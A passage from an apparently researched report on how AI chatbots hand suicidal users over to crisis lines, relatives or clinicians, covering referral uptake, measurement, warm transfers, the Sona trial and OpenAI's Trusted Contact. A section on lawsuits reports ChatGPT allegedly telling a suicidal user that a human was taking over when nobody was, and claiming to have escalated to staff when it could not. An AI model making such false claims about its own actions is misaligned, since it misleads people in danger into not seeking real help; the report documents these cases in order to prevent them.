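The survey shows that some people ignore a crisis line but still go to someone else, and a product that counts only calls will miss them. This is also a reason to offer both a crisis line and help contacting someone else. Ajmani and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, suggest that the chatbot help the user choose one person to contact and decide what to say. They add that this may not be suitable when someone needs emergency help. They did not test whether this approach would lead more users to reach a person than a referral alone.

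Companies hold most of the data that would show how many people act on a referral, and AI companies do not share their data on clicks. In August 2026, researchers at Crisis Text Line wrote in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that nobody had publicly reported or independently examined whether chatbots' referral features lead young people to use crisis services. They called for companies and crisis organisations to study together whether referred users make contact. They added that nobody had tested whether a chatbot can effectively deliver messages meant to reduce barriers to seeking help.

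### Why people don't call

Researchers have asked people why they would not, or did not, use a crisis service. The answers depend heavily on which options the researchers offered, as the gaps in this table show.

| Reason | Jaroszewski and colleagues: app users unlikely to use a service | Van der Burgt and colleagues: main reason of people taking a self-test | Coppersmith and colleagues: follow-ups after no service was used |
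|---|---|---|---|
| It would not help | Not offered | 21% | 46% |
| Not serious enough, or can handle it alone | Not offered | 39% | 42% |
| Just want to chat | 53% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Don't want the police called | 43% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Thoughts too intense, or scared to talk about feelings | 31% | 19% | Not offered |
| Don't trust professionals | 20% | Not offered | Not offered |
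| Too much time or effort | Not offered | Not offered | 20% |
| No phone | 14% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Scared that people will find out | Not offered | 11% | Not offered |

The Dutch participants could give only one reason and the others could give several, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Fear of the police was the second most common reason on Koko, but people chose it only 5 times out of 82 when ResourceBot asked what might stop them using a service. A deployer should ask its own users rather than copy a ranking from one of these studies.

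Some people don't act on a referral because they lack information, which a product can provide. For example, someone who says "I just want to chat" may not know that they can chat with a crisis counsellor by text. When ResourceBot asked people to choose between services to call and services to text, they chose texting 81 times out of 100, so the text option should usually come first.

Other reasons are judgements, and some may be right. If Ruth has tried a crisis line twice and found it useless, telling her its success rate won't change that experience. Coppersmith and colleagues cite a national survey in which only 23 of 388 people in serious distress had used 988, and 7 of the 23 said they were very likely to use it again. These numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that all reluctance is a misunderstanding. Some reluctant people may be better referred to someone they know.

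Believing that the problem isn't serious enough is a more dangerous reason for not seeking help, because people with severe suicidal thoughts often give it. The chatbot can tell users that their problem doesn't have to be serious for them to contact a crisis service, but it shouldn't argue with them about how ill they are.

Many of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed were avoiding other people in general, not just crisis lines. A third had turned to AI because they feared judgement, and a quarter because they didn't want to burden anyone. Telling them to call a stranger doesn't address either concern.

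A chatbot has one advantage over Koko's menu, which is that the user may already have given the reason. Here are some possible replies to Ruth, all invented:

- **"It won't help."** "It doesn't help everyone, though many people feel better by the end. Have you tried one before? What happened?"
- **"It's not that bad."** "You don't have to be in danger to contact them. Not wanting to be alive is enough."
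- **"I just want to talk to you."** "You can keep typing here. Would you text a counsellor as well? It works much like this, except that a person replies."
- **"I don't want to bother anyone."** "The counsellor is there to answer people who feel the way you do tonight."

Each reply answers one reason without pressing further. If Ruth gives a second reason, the chatbot can answer that too. If she gives a third, it should stop trying to persuade her and ask who else could be with her tonight.

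### Whether callers go on to later care

A crisis line often ends a conversation with a referral of its own, for instance to a therapist or a clinic, and many callers don't follow it. Spahn and colleagues summarise a study by Gould and colleagues that interviewed 376 people who had called the US crisis line. Of the callers who received a referral, 44% went on to use mental health care. Those already in treatment when they called were more likely to do so, so some of the 44% were probably continuing care they already had. Attitudes to treatment, its cost, and practical obstacles held back the callers who didn't use care.

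*The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues, 2023) found a similar share among users of krisenchat, a German service where people under 25 chat with trained counsellors. Four weeks after a counsellor had recommended further help, 120 of 247 users (48.6%) said they had contacted the service or person suggested. About a third of all 247 had already had an appointment or talk, or had scheduled one. "Further help" is a broad category here, and in a fifth of cases it included the user's parents.

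The true rate is probably lower. Krisenchat held 6,724 first counselling sessions during the study, but most users were not eligible for the follow-up survey, which was open only to those who had completed an earlier survey and agreed to further contact. People who do both are likely to be more organised and more satisfied than other users. The researchers also excluded young people if counsellors thought their welfare was at risk, and this group may face the greatest obstacles.

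Users who did not follow the recommendation most often mentioned stigma (47%) and not knowing enough about mental health or the help available (46%). Wanting to manage alone and having a family that disapproved of such services each came up in 42% of cases. Users who followed the recommendation were more confident in their ability to solve problems. This fits the advice to make the next step small. "Email the school counsellor" is easier to do than "seek professional support", and a chatbot can help write the email.

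Neither study had a comparison group, so neither can show how many people would have sought care without the crisis line. In these studies, even a conversation with a trained person was followed by further care only about half the time.

### Measuring a handoff

A product can measure its own handoff in five stages. Each count gets closer to what matters and is harder to obtain.

| Count | How to get it | What it hides |
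|---|---|---|
| Referral shown | Log each appearance on screen, and count people as well as appearances | Whether the user noticed it, and whether they were in danger |
| Tap | Log each use of the call, text or chat button | Taps made by mistake or out of curiosity, and calls by people who dialled the number themselves |
| Connection | Ask the crisis line to count contacts that arrive through a dedicated link or text keyword | People who gave up before a counsellor replied, and people who went to a different service |
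| Conversation | Ask the crisis line how many of those contacts became a real exchange with a counsellor | Whether the conversation helped |
| Later care | Ask users who have agreed to a follow-up some weeks later | Everyone who doesn't answer, and whether those who got care would have done so anyway |

Suppose a product shows a referral to 10,000 people, and 500 tap the button, 300 reach the crisis line and 200 have a conversation. Only 2% of the people who saw the referral talked to a counsellor, but the company could truthfully announce that 60% of taps led to a connection, or that two-thirds of connections became conversations. A company should publish the number at every stage, starting with the number of people shown the referral.

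#### Who counts as shown

Even the 2% figure is hard to interpret, because many of the people who see a referral don't need one. The classifier in the earlier calculation flagged about 8,000 users, of whom 1,500 were truly at risk. If 160 of the 8,000 contacted a crisis line, uptake would be 2%. If all 160 were among those at risk, uptake in that group would be nearly 11%. Uptake can also fall when a product starts showing its banner to more people, even if it is helping more of them. A company should therefore use its reviews of flagged conversations to report uptake separately for people with real signs of risk.

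#### What a tap means

Taps are easy to count, but they don't show whether someone contacted a service. ResourceBot's participants also had a permanent list of services in their app. During the study, they selected a service from it 199 times and reported one call to a crisis line. Many were presumably just looking.

Broad definitions of "conversion" make referral rates even harder to interpret. In their Australian campaign, Onie and colleagues counted a conversion whenever a visitor clicked a link to call a service, opened the list of services, downloaded a file or spent more than two minutes on the site. By this measure, 23% of the people who clicked on the advert converted, compared with 15% in the US campaign, where only a call counted. The Australian rate is higher, but it is weaker evidence that anyone got help.

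Counting taps on a crisis line's number also misses some of the people who call. A user might see the number on her laptop and dial it on her phone, or remember it the following night. If she closes the app ten seconds after the banner appears, she may be calling 988 or she may have given up. The product's data look the same in both cases, so a team shouldn't count her departure as a success or a failure without asking her.

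A team that has to increase taps can do it without helping anyone, for instance by making the button larger or easier to hit by accident. It should judge a new design by connections and conversations, and use taps only to find out where people get stuck.

#### What the crisis line has to count

Only the crisis line knows whether a contact became a conversation, and many may not. Krisenchat received 10,614 requests during the German study, and 37% of them did not lead to a full counselling session. Some users left or didn't accept the terms, and in other cases no counsellor was free. A company that counted every request as a full session would have overstated the number of sessions by more than half.

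The crisis line can send the company weekly totals without names, phone numbers or transcripts, and neither side needs to match callers to chats. If only a handful of people made contact in a week, the crisis line should combine several weeks so that nobody can identify them. A dedicated link or keyword should never be the only way to reach the crisis line, because some users will not want it to know which product sent them.

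#### Comparing two referrals

None of these counts shows what the referral caused. To find out, a company can randomly assign users to one of two versions of a referral and compare how many in each group reach a counsellor. Both groups should see a working crisis line, and only the wording, timing or layout should differ.

Such a test needs a lot of people when uptake is low. A company would need around 3,800 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in conversations from 2% to 3%. A product as large as ChatGPT would have enough within a day. A small wellbeing app might need years, and would do better to pool its results with other deployers or interview a few dozen users about what put them off.

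The company also has to decide what to tell users about the test. Koko relied on its terms of service, which allowed it to use people's posts for research, while the Dutch researchers asked for consent first. Asking is more respectful, but it limits the test to people willing to take part. A reasonable compromise is to tell users in advance, when they are not in crisis, that the company compares ways of offering help, and to let them opt out without losing access to the crisis line.

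#### Following up

The chatbot can also ask the user directly. When Ruth next opens the app, it might say, "Last night was very hard. Did you manage to talk to anyone?" Her answer could include a call to her brother as well as one to 988, and she could also say that she tried and nobody answered. The chatbot should ask once, accept any answer and offer help again if she still needs it.

Some weeks after a referral, the company can ask users whether they have seen a doctor or therapist, whether they were already seeing one before the referral, and whether the referral made any difference. Most people won't reply, and those at higher risk may be less likely to. So the company should publish two figures, as the Koko researchers did, one for the people who answered and one that counts everyone else as not having got help. If the company surveys 1,000 people, 100 reply, and 40 of those have seen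 someone, the two figures are 40% and 4%. With a gap that wide, the survey has established little, and the company needs to get more people to answer, perhaps by asking a single question they can answer in one tap.

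## Connecting the user directly to a person

In a cold handoff, Ruth has to get through a menu, wait, and then explain to a stranger what she just spent half an hour typing. A warm handoff spares her much of this. People who run phone systems call a warm handoff an attended transfer. The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy also uses that term in its report on 988.

### Who offers live transfer

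No major chatbot seems to connect users directly to a person in 2026. Early in the year, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed suicide or self-harm cases to direct human support, and none appears to have announced a live transfer since. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to call, text or chat with a crisis line and explain what they are going through in their own words. The buttons in Claude and Gemini make it quicker to reach a counsellor, but they are still cold handoffs.

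Some specialised products come closer to a direct connection. CallSphere sells AI agents that answer the phone for mental health practices. Its founder, Shankaran, says the agent transfers callers in crisis to 988, or to a local mobile crisis team if the practice has a partnership with one, and stays on the line until it has confirmed the connection. This is a marketing claim, and nobody seems to have published a test of it, but the design is plausible because an agent already on a phone call can add another person to it. The mental health chatbot Sona's own clinicians call users after an alert, which is operator outreach rather than a live transfer.

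Crisis services already transfer people among themselves. Emergency dispatchers in California and Washington State pass some 911 callers to 988. SAMHSA (2025) trains 988 centres in warm handoffs as part of follow-up care. Some crisis lines also move people from software to a human within their own service. The Social Science Research Council describes automated tools that scan messages for signs of high risk so that the most urgent cases reach a counsellor quickly.

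So crisis lines have much of the skill and some of the technology to take transfers from chatbots, but they seem to lack an agreement to do so and the money for staff. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chat log, says in an interview with Frances (2025), *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, that chatbot companies should put some of their funding into services like 988 so that people are ready to take direct handoffs.

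### The steps of a warm handoff

Suppose a crisis line has agreed to take transfers from the chatbot Ruth is using. She has said she doesn't want to be alive, and that she hasn't hurt herself and isn't about to. (If she had, the chatbot should tell her to call 911 and not put her in a queue.) The handoff could then go like this:

1. **Check that a counsellor is free.** The crisis line's system can report its waiting time without learning anything about Ruth. It seems more natural to ask her first, but if she says yes and nobody is available, she has worked up the courage for nothing.
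2. **Ask for her consent.** The chatbot might say, "A crisis counsellor could join you here by text in about four minutes. Would you like that?" It should explain that the counsellor works for a separate organisation and may send help if her life seems to be in immediate danger. If she says no, the number stays on screen and the conversation continues.
3. **Agree what to do if the connection drops.** She should know how to reach the crisis line herself before she needs to.
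4. **Show her a short summary and send it if she approves.** She can change it, or send nothing.
5. **Keep her company while she waits.** The chatbot tells her if the wait changes, and keeps the conversation on getting through the next few minutes.
6. **Confirm that a person has taken over.** An automatic "thanks for contacting us" doesn't count, and nor do 988's opening prompts, so the product needs a signal that a counsellor has joined, or has to ask Ruth.
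7. **Stop talking.** Once the counsellor has replied, a chatbot that keeps adding suggestions gives her two conversations to follow.

A draft procedure from Cal OES, California's emergency services office, has several of the same steps. Under it, a 911 dispatcher who transfers someone to 988 tells the caller about the transfer, asks them to stay on the line, and explains that they can call, text or chat with 988 directly if the call drops. This takes a couple of sentences, and a chatbot should be just as brief.

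While Ruth waits for the counsellor, the chatbot shouldn't start exploring her childhood, because a long, absorbing conversation might make her lose interest in the counsellor. Whiteside suggests that the chatbot say "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes", offer to connect the user to 988, and share some steps for lowering stress while they are on the line. Paced breathing is one technique she recommends. The chatbot could also help Ruth decide on her first sentence to the counsellor.

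Handing a user over by phone is harder than by text. When a user taps a number, their phone opens its own calling app, and the chatbot can't detect whether a counsellor answers, a recording plays or the user hangs up. A product can avoid this by placing the call itself and connecting both people, but then a confidential call passes through its system. For most products, a text conversation in the same window is probably a better place to start.

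#### When nobody answers or the user leaves

The company should decide in advance how long Ruth will wait before the chatbot offers an alternative. If the chatbot told her to expect a four-minute wait, then after five or six minutes it should say, "Nobody has joined yet. I can keep trying, or you could call 988 now." The phone line may have someone free when the chat line doesn't. Leaving her with a spinning icon when nobody ever joins would be worse than a cold handoff, since she could have spent those minutes calling.

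If she closes the app, the product should notify the crisis line that she has left, so that a counsellor isn't waiting for her. When she comes back, the chatbot can explain the status of the transfer and offer to try again. A counsellor can text her if she gave a number and agreed to this beforehand. She may have left to call her brother, so her departure alone isn't a good reason to look up her identity or alert someone else.

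Some proposals would stop the chatbot at this point. One, published by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), would pause a chatbot if it detected a second expression of crisis within 72 hours. The user would see a supportive message and the 988 number, and the chatbot would not resume until a human moderator had reviewed the chat. This would prevent the very long conversations in which safeguards tend to fail, but the moderator would only read the transcript, and the user would still have to contact the crisis line alone. Someone who triggers the pause at one in the morning could wait a long time for the review, and a false alarm would shut out a user who was never in danger.

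### What to tell the counsellor

The summary needs only a few lines, because the counsellor has to read it while she waits for a reply and will ask about suicide anyway.

| Information | Send it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants to be called | Yes, if she offers a name | It needn't be her real one |
| What she said about wanting to die, in her own words | Yes | A paraphrase can make it sound milder or more severe |
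| Whether she has hurt herself, has a plan or intends to act | Yes, including "not asked" | The counsellor needs to know what nobody has checked |
| What she wants from the conversation, and the language she prefers | Yes | It gives the counsellor a place to start |
| Advice she has already rejected | Yes, briefly | Hearing it again may annoy her |
| A risk score from the classifier | No | Most alerts are false, and a low score could make the counsellor less careful |
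| A diagnosis that the model has guessed | No | It may be wrong and is hard to shake off |
| The whole transcript | No, unless she asks | It is too long to read and contains other people's secrets |
| Her phone number or address | Only if she agrees to this separately | It changes what the crisis line can do |

A chatbot needs separate consent to share a user's phone number or address because some people choose a crisis line for its anonymity. Sharing either without asking would remove anonymity the user may be relying on and make it easier to send police to her home. Having that information could also allow the crisis line to save her life if she collapsed during the conversation. The chatbot can explain both possibilities in a sentence and let her choose.

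Here is an invented summary for Ruth:

> Ruth would like to text rather than talk. Tonight she wrote, "I don't want to be alive any more." She says she hasn't hurt herself and isn't about to. The chatbot hasn't asked whether she has a plan. She is nervous and doesn't know how to start. She has a brother she trusts but doesn't want to wake him. An AI system wrote this and Ruth has checked it.

The last sentence is there so the counsellor knows how far to trust the rest. Models make mistakes in summaries, and wrongly reporting "no plan" could be dangerous, so the counsellor should ask the user again whether they have a plan.

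Only the counsellor who takes the conversation, and possibly a supervisor, needs to see the summary. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that today's chatbots lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so the two organisations should write their own rules into a contract. The contract should set how long each side keeps the summary, forbid using it for advertising or training models, and bar the crisis line from sending details of the conversation back to the AI company. The company only needs to know that a counsellor joined.

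### Whether warm handoffs work better

Most of the evidence comes from primary care, where a doctor introduces the patient in person to a psychologist or another mental health worker during the same visit. According to *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care*, the introduction is meant to make the patient see the new person as a trusted part of the same team, and most of the literature supports the practice.

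The results for warm handoffs are mixed. *Developing an innovative pediatric integrated mental health care program* summarises several studies. Peters and colleagues found that attendance at children's first appointments rose from 51% to 78% with warm handoffs, and a systematic review found that patients engaged more with services. But another study found warm handoffs less effective for adults whose main language was Spanish. The increase in children's attendance is only a correlation, and families who had time to stay and meet the therapist may have been more likely to come back anyway.

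There are also comparisons from outside mental health. *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs*, a systematic review, looked at how clinics refer patients for help with needs such as childcare, work and fuel bills. In a direct referral, staff typically contact the service for the patient, while in an indirect one they give the patient the service's details.

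| What researchers counted | Less help with the referral | More help with the referral |
|---|---|---|
| Children attending a first mental health appointment (Peters and colleagues) | 51% | 78% |
| Children connected with an education resource | 18% | 41% |
| Children attending a development programme | 11% | 25% |
| Patients connected with the service, before and after a clinic changed its approach | 5% | 75% |
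| Participants using the service they were referred to, without and with extra help on site | 17.4% | 21.4% (no significant difference) |
| Participants in that same study who connected with the on-site advocate | 4.4% | 32.8% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to a chatbot. Extra help on site didn't detectably increase the share of people who went on to use the outside service, but many more people talked to the on-site advocate. The study design partly explains that difference, since the control group got only the indirect referral. Still, it suggests that people accept help from someone who is present more readily than they seek it elsewhere. A counsellor who joins Ruth's chat is present in much the same way.

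These figures can't be assumed to apply to anonymous chatbot users. A patient may trust a therapist because their doctor does, but a chatbot has no working relationship with the counsellor it recommends. Clinic staff know the patient's name, can book the appointment and can phone if the patient misses it. Patients may also stay through an introduction because leaving would be awkward, whereas a chatbot user can easily close the app. Many chatbot users also chose a machine because they didn't want to talk to a person.

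Other differences favour the chatbot. Clinic patients usually have to come back another day, whereas Ruth would only have to keep typing. Warm handoffs also take clinicians' time. In *Formative evaluation prior to implementation of a brief treatment*, a doctor said they needed a room and an extra 10 or 15 minutes, which discouraged people from doing them. A chatbot can easily wait with a user for an hour, though the counsellor's time is still scarce.

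A live transfer would probably help people who are willing to talk to someone but have trouble reaching them, and do little for people who don't want a counsellor. If 20 in every 1,000 people shown a referral now reach a counsellor, doubling that number, as direct referral did for the education resource, would still leave 960 who don't reach one.

#### Emergency departments, 911 and mobile teams

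Emergency departments would be a closer parallel, because they often send suicidal people home with a phone number, but direct comparisons of their warm and cold handoffs are hard to find. The evidence on mobile crisis teams has a similar gap. Workshop slides from SAMHSA (2026) list better follow-up as an evidence-based outcome of these teams' warm handoffs, but give no figure for the improvement.

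Transfers between 911 and 988 are the closest equivalent to a chatbot's live transfer, since the caller is in distress and the second service answers within minutes. The Washington State Department of Health (2026) used staff surveys and the crisis centres' call records to evaluate a scheme that warm-transfers mental health calls from 911 to 988. Those sources can show how many calls were transferred and whether staff thought the process worked, but not whether callers would have done worse if they had only been given the number.

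In Tucson, a mobile crisis team resolves about 85% of the situations it attends without taking the person elsewhere, and the rate is the same whether the person first called 911 or the crisis line, according to CrisisTalk. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that contacting the wrong service first need not lead to a worse outcome. The finding does not compare warm transfers with cold ones. The same article reports that a mobile team still goes out for about 60% of the mental health calls diverted from 911, because people who call 911 expect someone to come. Chatbot users presumably have expectations too, and for most of them that means communicating by typing.

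Staff can be an obstacle even when the technology works. MindSite News' *Chicago Research Team Working to Help 988 and 911 Work Better Together* reports that 911 and 988 workers may distrust each other and fear liability if a transferred call goes wrong. 988 staff also worry that an armed response could lead to injury or arrest. A federal guide described by CrisisTalk tries to address these concerns through written agreements, safety questions to ask before a transfer, and procedures for transfers in both directions. The Cal OES procedure is looser, providing only that dispatchers may attempt a warm handoff "when feasible". A chatbot company and a crisis line will need something closer to the federal version, including a way for the counsellor to refuse a transfer or send the person to 911.

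### The Sona study

The most detailed evidence on human contact after a chatbot alert comes from the Sona trial (Glasner et al., October 2026), which tested operator outreach.

The trial had two phases with different participants, all US adults recruited from online research panels. Everyone answered the PHQ-9 in the app. Anyone who gave a positive answer to its question about suicidal thoughts immediately saw a message listing crisis services and saying that a member of the Sona team would contact them. At the same time, an alert went to the clinicians' Slack channel. The first clinician to take the case marked it with an "eyes" emoji and phoned the participant. If nobody answered, the clinician emailed a list of services, and staff tried to reach the participant up to three more times over the next three days.

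Phase 2 added Sona's classifier, and let clinicians use text messages as well as calls.

| | Phase 1 (April 2026) | Phase 2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650, all with at least mild depression or anxiety symptoms |
| Clinicians on duty | 8 am to 7:30 pm Eastern time, Monday to Friday | 24 hours a day, five days a week |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time from alert to first attempt | 11.2 minutes (median 5.4, longest 54) | 11.5 minutes (median 7, longest 58) |
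| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| People reached who said they were already getting mental health care | 18 (72%) | 44 (60%) |

Eleven minutes was a fast response, but participants took the questionnaire when clinicians were on duty. The classifier read each conversation only after it had ended, so someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts at the start of a long chat waited longer than the figure suggests. In phase 2, the researchers could calculate the response time for only 91 of the 284 alerts.

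Most people never spoke to anyone. The share of people reached rose from 31% in phase 1 to 42% in phase 2, but the increase can't be credited to text messages alone. Phase 2 counted alerts over a whole month, so some people had several chances to respond. Clinicians got through after 98 of the 284 alerts, or 35%, which is only slightly better than phase 1. Texts accounted for 28 of those 98 contacts, compared with 58 by phone and 5 by email. Texting is still worth including because it is cheap and some people respond only to texts. Email did very little in phase 1, when two of the 56 people who got an email after missing the call replied.

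Many people who didn't answer the phone kept using the chatbot. In phase 1, 48 of the 56 people clinicians couldn't reach by phone later had at least one more conversation with Sona, and those 48 had a median of six. In phase 2, 55 of the 99 also came back. The obvious improvement is for the chatbot to say, "One of our clinicians tried to call you. Would you rather they texted, or messaged you here?" Glasner and colleagues suggest studying prompts of this kind.

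Few of the people clinicians reached were in immediate danger. None of the 22 who completed the follow-up questions in phase 1 was thinking of killing themselves at that moment. In phase 2, 53 people completed 71 assessments, of which 30 were negative, 40 showed recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt but no current thoughts, and one showed current thoughts. Fifteen people, about 9% of those who had triggered an alert, made a safety plan. Many of the others presumably didn't need one or already had a therapist.

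#### The one acute case

The person with current suicidal thoughts had triggered an alert at the start of the study. Clinicians called, emailed and texted without success. A month later, the person triggered another alert, ignored the call, but replied to text messages and said they had made concrete plans. They turned down a fuller assessment and a safety plan. The clinician sent them information about crisis services and tried their emergency contact, who didn't respond. The clinician then asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. The service worked with local police, who met the person face to face. The person denied wanting to die, accepted information about local services and did not go to hospital. The county service later followed up.

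The first round of outreach missed the study's most serious case. Glasner and colleagues treat the case as an example of the system working, and in the second month it did. Texting seems to have made the difference, since this person never picked up the phone. Nobody can tell how many similar cases there were among the people who never replied.

#### Surprise at being called

The researchers interviewed seven people from phase 2 about the alerts. Several found the contact reassuring, and one said it made them feel that people were concerned about them. Several were also surprised that a human had called, including some who remembered reading that this might happen. They had expected an automated message or assumed that nobody would follow through.

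One of the seven volunteers interviewed wanted a separate page at sign-up explaining that staff might call, rather than a line buried in the terms of service. Another suggested showing how soon to expect the call. A third had felt uneasy about giving emergency contacts' numbers to someone who called unexpectedly. A product can easily address these concerns by explaining the calls in advance, repeating the explanation when an alert goes out, and showing the number the clinician will call from so that the user knows whom to trust. But the volunteers had agreed to talk to researchers, each for a $50 gift card, and their views can't be taken to represent those of people who didn't answer a call from an unknown number.

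#### Staffing and what the study leaves open

Clinicians were on duty only on weekdays, and eight of the 50 alerts from conversations, about one in six, came at the weekend. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. There were 50 conversation alerts among 650 people in a month. At that rate, a product with 100,000 similar users would generate about 250 a day. A general-purpose chatbot would have far more users but a lower alert rate, because everyone in phase 2 had symptoms.

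The participants were probably easier to reach than most chatbot users. They had joined a study, given a phone number and an emergency contact, and been told that somebody might call. Many were employed or insured, which may also explain why so many already had care. But the warning may have led some people to hide suicidal thoughts or avoid unknown numbers. An anonymous user of a general-purpose chatbot may have given only an email address, and email was the contact method that worked worst.

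The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls prevented any harm or did more than the on-screen message alone. The authors' affiliations include the clinical affairs department of Digital Therapeutics, Inc., apparently the company behind Sona, so they had an interest in the system looking workable. They do report the low contact rates plainly. An independent team should compare the same outreach with a live transfer offered during the conversation.

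### When a chatbot says a human is coming and nobody is

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025 after talking to ChatGPT for more than four hours. His parents are suing OpenAI. According to Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT had told him on 4 July that it was "letting a human take over from here" and that this person was trained to support him. When he asked whether it could do that, it replied that it couldn't and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation got heavy. On the night he died, three weeks later, it allegedly sent the message five more times. Only one of these messages mentioned 988, and ChatGPT didn't contact anyone.

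Later accounts add little. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the false handoff among the family's claims. Daily Citizen's *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o* says Shamblin first saw the message months before his death, but the dates in the complaint put it at about three weeks. Tech Justice Law reports that the case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California. The family's claims remain allegations.

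A second lawsuit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), describes something similar in a case that didn't involve suicide. It was filed for Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur. When Brooks came out of a delusion that he says ChatGPT had fed, he told it to report its own behaviour to OpenAI's safety staff. According to Daily Citizen, ChatGPT replied that it had alerted employees and escalated the matter, though it had no way to do either.

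It isn't clear what produced the message Shamblin saw. OpenAI might have written a fixed text for a feature that never launched, or the model might have made it up. ChatGPT's remark that the message "pops up automatically" suggests a fixed text, but this is weak evidence because models often have little information about the product around them. A developer can easily delete a fixed message, but preventing invented ones requires training, testing and a check on the model's replies.

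Falsely promising to connect a user to a counsellor is more dangerous than only giving them a phone number. A person who believes a counsellor is on the way has a good reason not to call one. Once they discover the truth, they may also reasonably ignore the next safety message, even if it is real.

The safest approach is to let the model describe a handoff only in terms of what the system has actually confirmed.

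| What has happened | What the chatbot can say |
|---|---|
| The product has no transfer function | "I can't contact anyone for you. I can help you write a first text to 988." |
| A counsellor is free, but Ruth hasn't agreed | "I can ask a counsellor to join us. Shall I?" |
| The product has sent the request | "I've asked for a counsellor. Nobody has joined yet." |
| A counsellor has replied | "The counsellor is here now. I'll leave you to talk." |
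| The transfer has failed | "I couldn't get anyone. Please call 988 now. I'm still here while you do." |
| The product has alerted its own staff | "Our staff will try to call you. I don't know yet whether they'll get through, so please don't wait for them if you need help now." |

Ordinary software should write the messages that report a handoff's progress, using signals from the crisis line. A separate check can block any other reply in which the model says it has called, alerted or notified someone, unless a record shows that it did. Testers should ask "Can you really do that?" and "Is someone coming?" late in long conversations, when models are most likely to make false claims. If a false claim reaches the user, the chatbot should correct it at once and give the crisis line's number in the same message.

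A company with staff can still promise too much. Sona's on-screen message told users that a member of the team would contact them, but in phase 1 clinicians failed to reach 69% of the people who saw it. "We'll try to call you within the hour" would have been more accurate on weekdays, but false at the weekend.

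## Alerting a relative, a trusted contact or the emergency services

Sona's clinicians reached fewer than half of the people they tried to contact. When a user ignores a referral and doesn't answer the phone, only the people around them or the emergency services can still act. Alerting anyone else means telling them that the user may be suicidal, possibly against the user's wishes.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

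OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact in ChatGPT on 7 May 2026. It alerts one adult whom the user has chosen in advance. If Ruth chose her brother, it would work as follows, according to OpenAI:

1. **Ruth adds her brother in ChatGPT's settings.** She has to give his email address and can add his phone number.
2. **He accepts within a week.** The invitation explains the role. If he declines or lets it expire, she can choose someone else.
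3. **An automated system flags a conversation** in which Ruth seems to be seriously considering suicide.
4. **ChatGPT tells Ruth that it may notify her brother.** It encourages her to contact him herself and suggests ways to begin.
5. **Trained staff review the conversation**, with a target of under an hour.
6. **Her brother gets a short message** if the reviewers share the concern. It gives the general reason and asks him to check on her, but includes nothing she wrote.

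OpenAI promises on its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that nobody will review the conversation or alert Ruth's brother unless she receives the notice in step 4. The notice gives her a chance to call him before he hears from OpenAI. It also warns a user who is determined to keep their distress secret. Ruth could then remove her brother as a contact, and the removal instructions are unclear about whether that would stop the alert.

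Her brother would have little information, because OpenAI's sample message doesn't include when the conversation took place, whether she has a suicide plan or where she is. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises him to ask her plainly about suicide, and to call the emergency services if she has a plan or can't stay safe. If he can't reach her, he should try another way or find someone else who can check on her. The page also states that he isn't responsible for keeping her safe. This is good advice, but he should read it when he accepts the role, before any alert arrives. Adding the time of the conversation to the alert would help him judge how urgent it is without revealing what she wrote.

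OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. The review may take an hour, and the contact's phone may be on silent, so the feature is too slow for someone who is about to act.

#### Few people may know about it

Users must set up Trusted Contact in advance, so it only works if they know it exists. In September 2026, NPR reported that its reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users they asked had never seen the feature mentioned. A colleague then created a new account, and the app didn't mention it during sign-up. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app, then corrected itself when challenged.

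OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of the feature but gave no figures, and that it was working on a version for voice mode. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. A suggestion then may come too late, because the contact still has to accept. Holly Wilcox told NPR that the company should ideally offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. The obvious time is at sign-up, much as a doctor's receptionist asks new patients for an emergency contact.

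Even with better publicity, some of the people who most need a contact won't name one. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. But in focus groups held by Ursula Whiteside's organisation, people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt asked for this kind of option, and wanted to choose someone while they were thinking clearly. So the feature probably suits people who already know they have crises and have someone to tell. It would help much less with someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who had hidden the extent of her suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her.

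Trusted Contact is unavailable in workplace and university accounts, and each user can have only one contact. A deployer building a similar feature should allow at least two, in case the first is asleep, abroad or contributing to the user's distress.

### Alerts to parents

Parental alerts usually require a parent to link their account to the teenager's, but the teenager doesn't have to choose a contact. OpenAI introduced these alerts in September 2025 for suicide, self-harm and violence, and added eating disorders in August 2026. Human reviewers check a flagged conversation before the parent gets an email, text or push notification. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that parents receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe and can't read the conversations.

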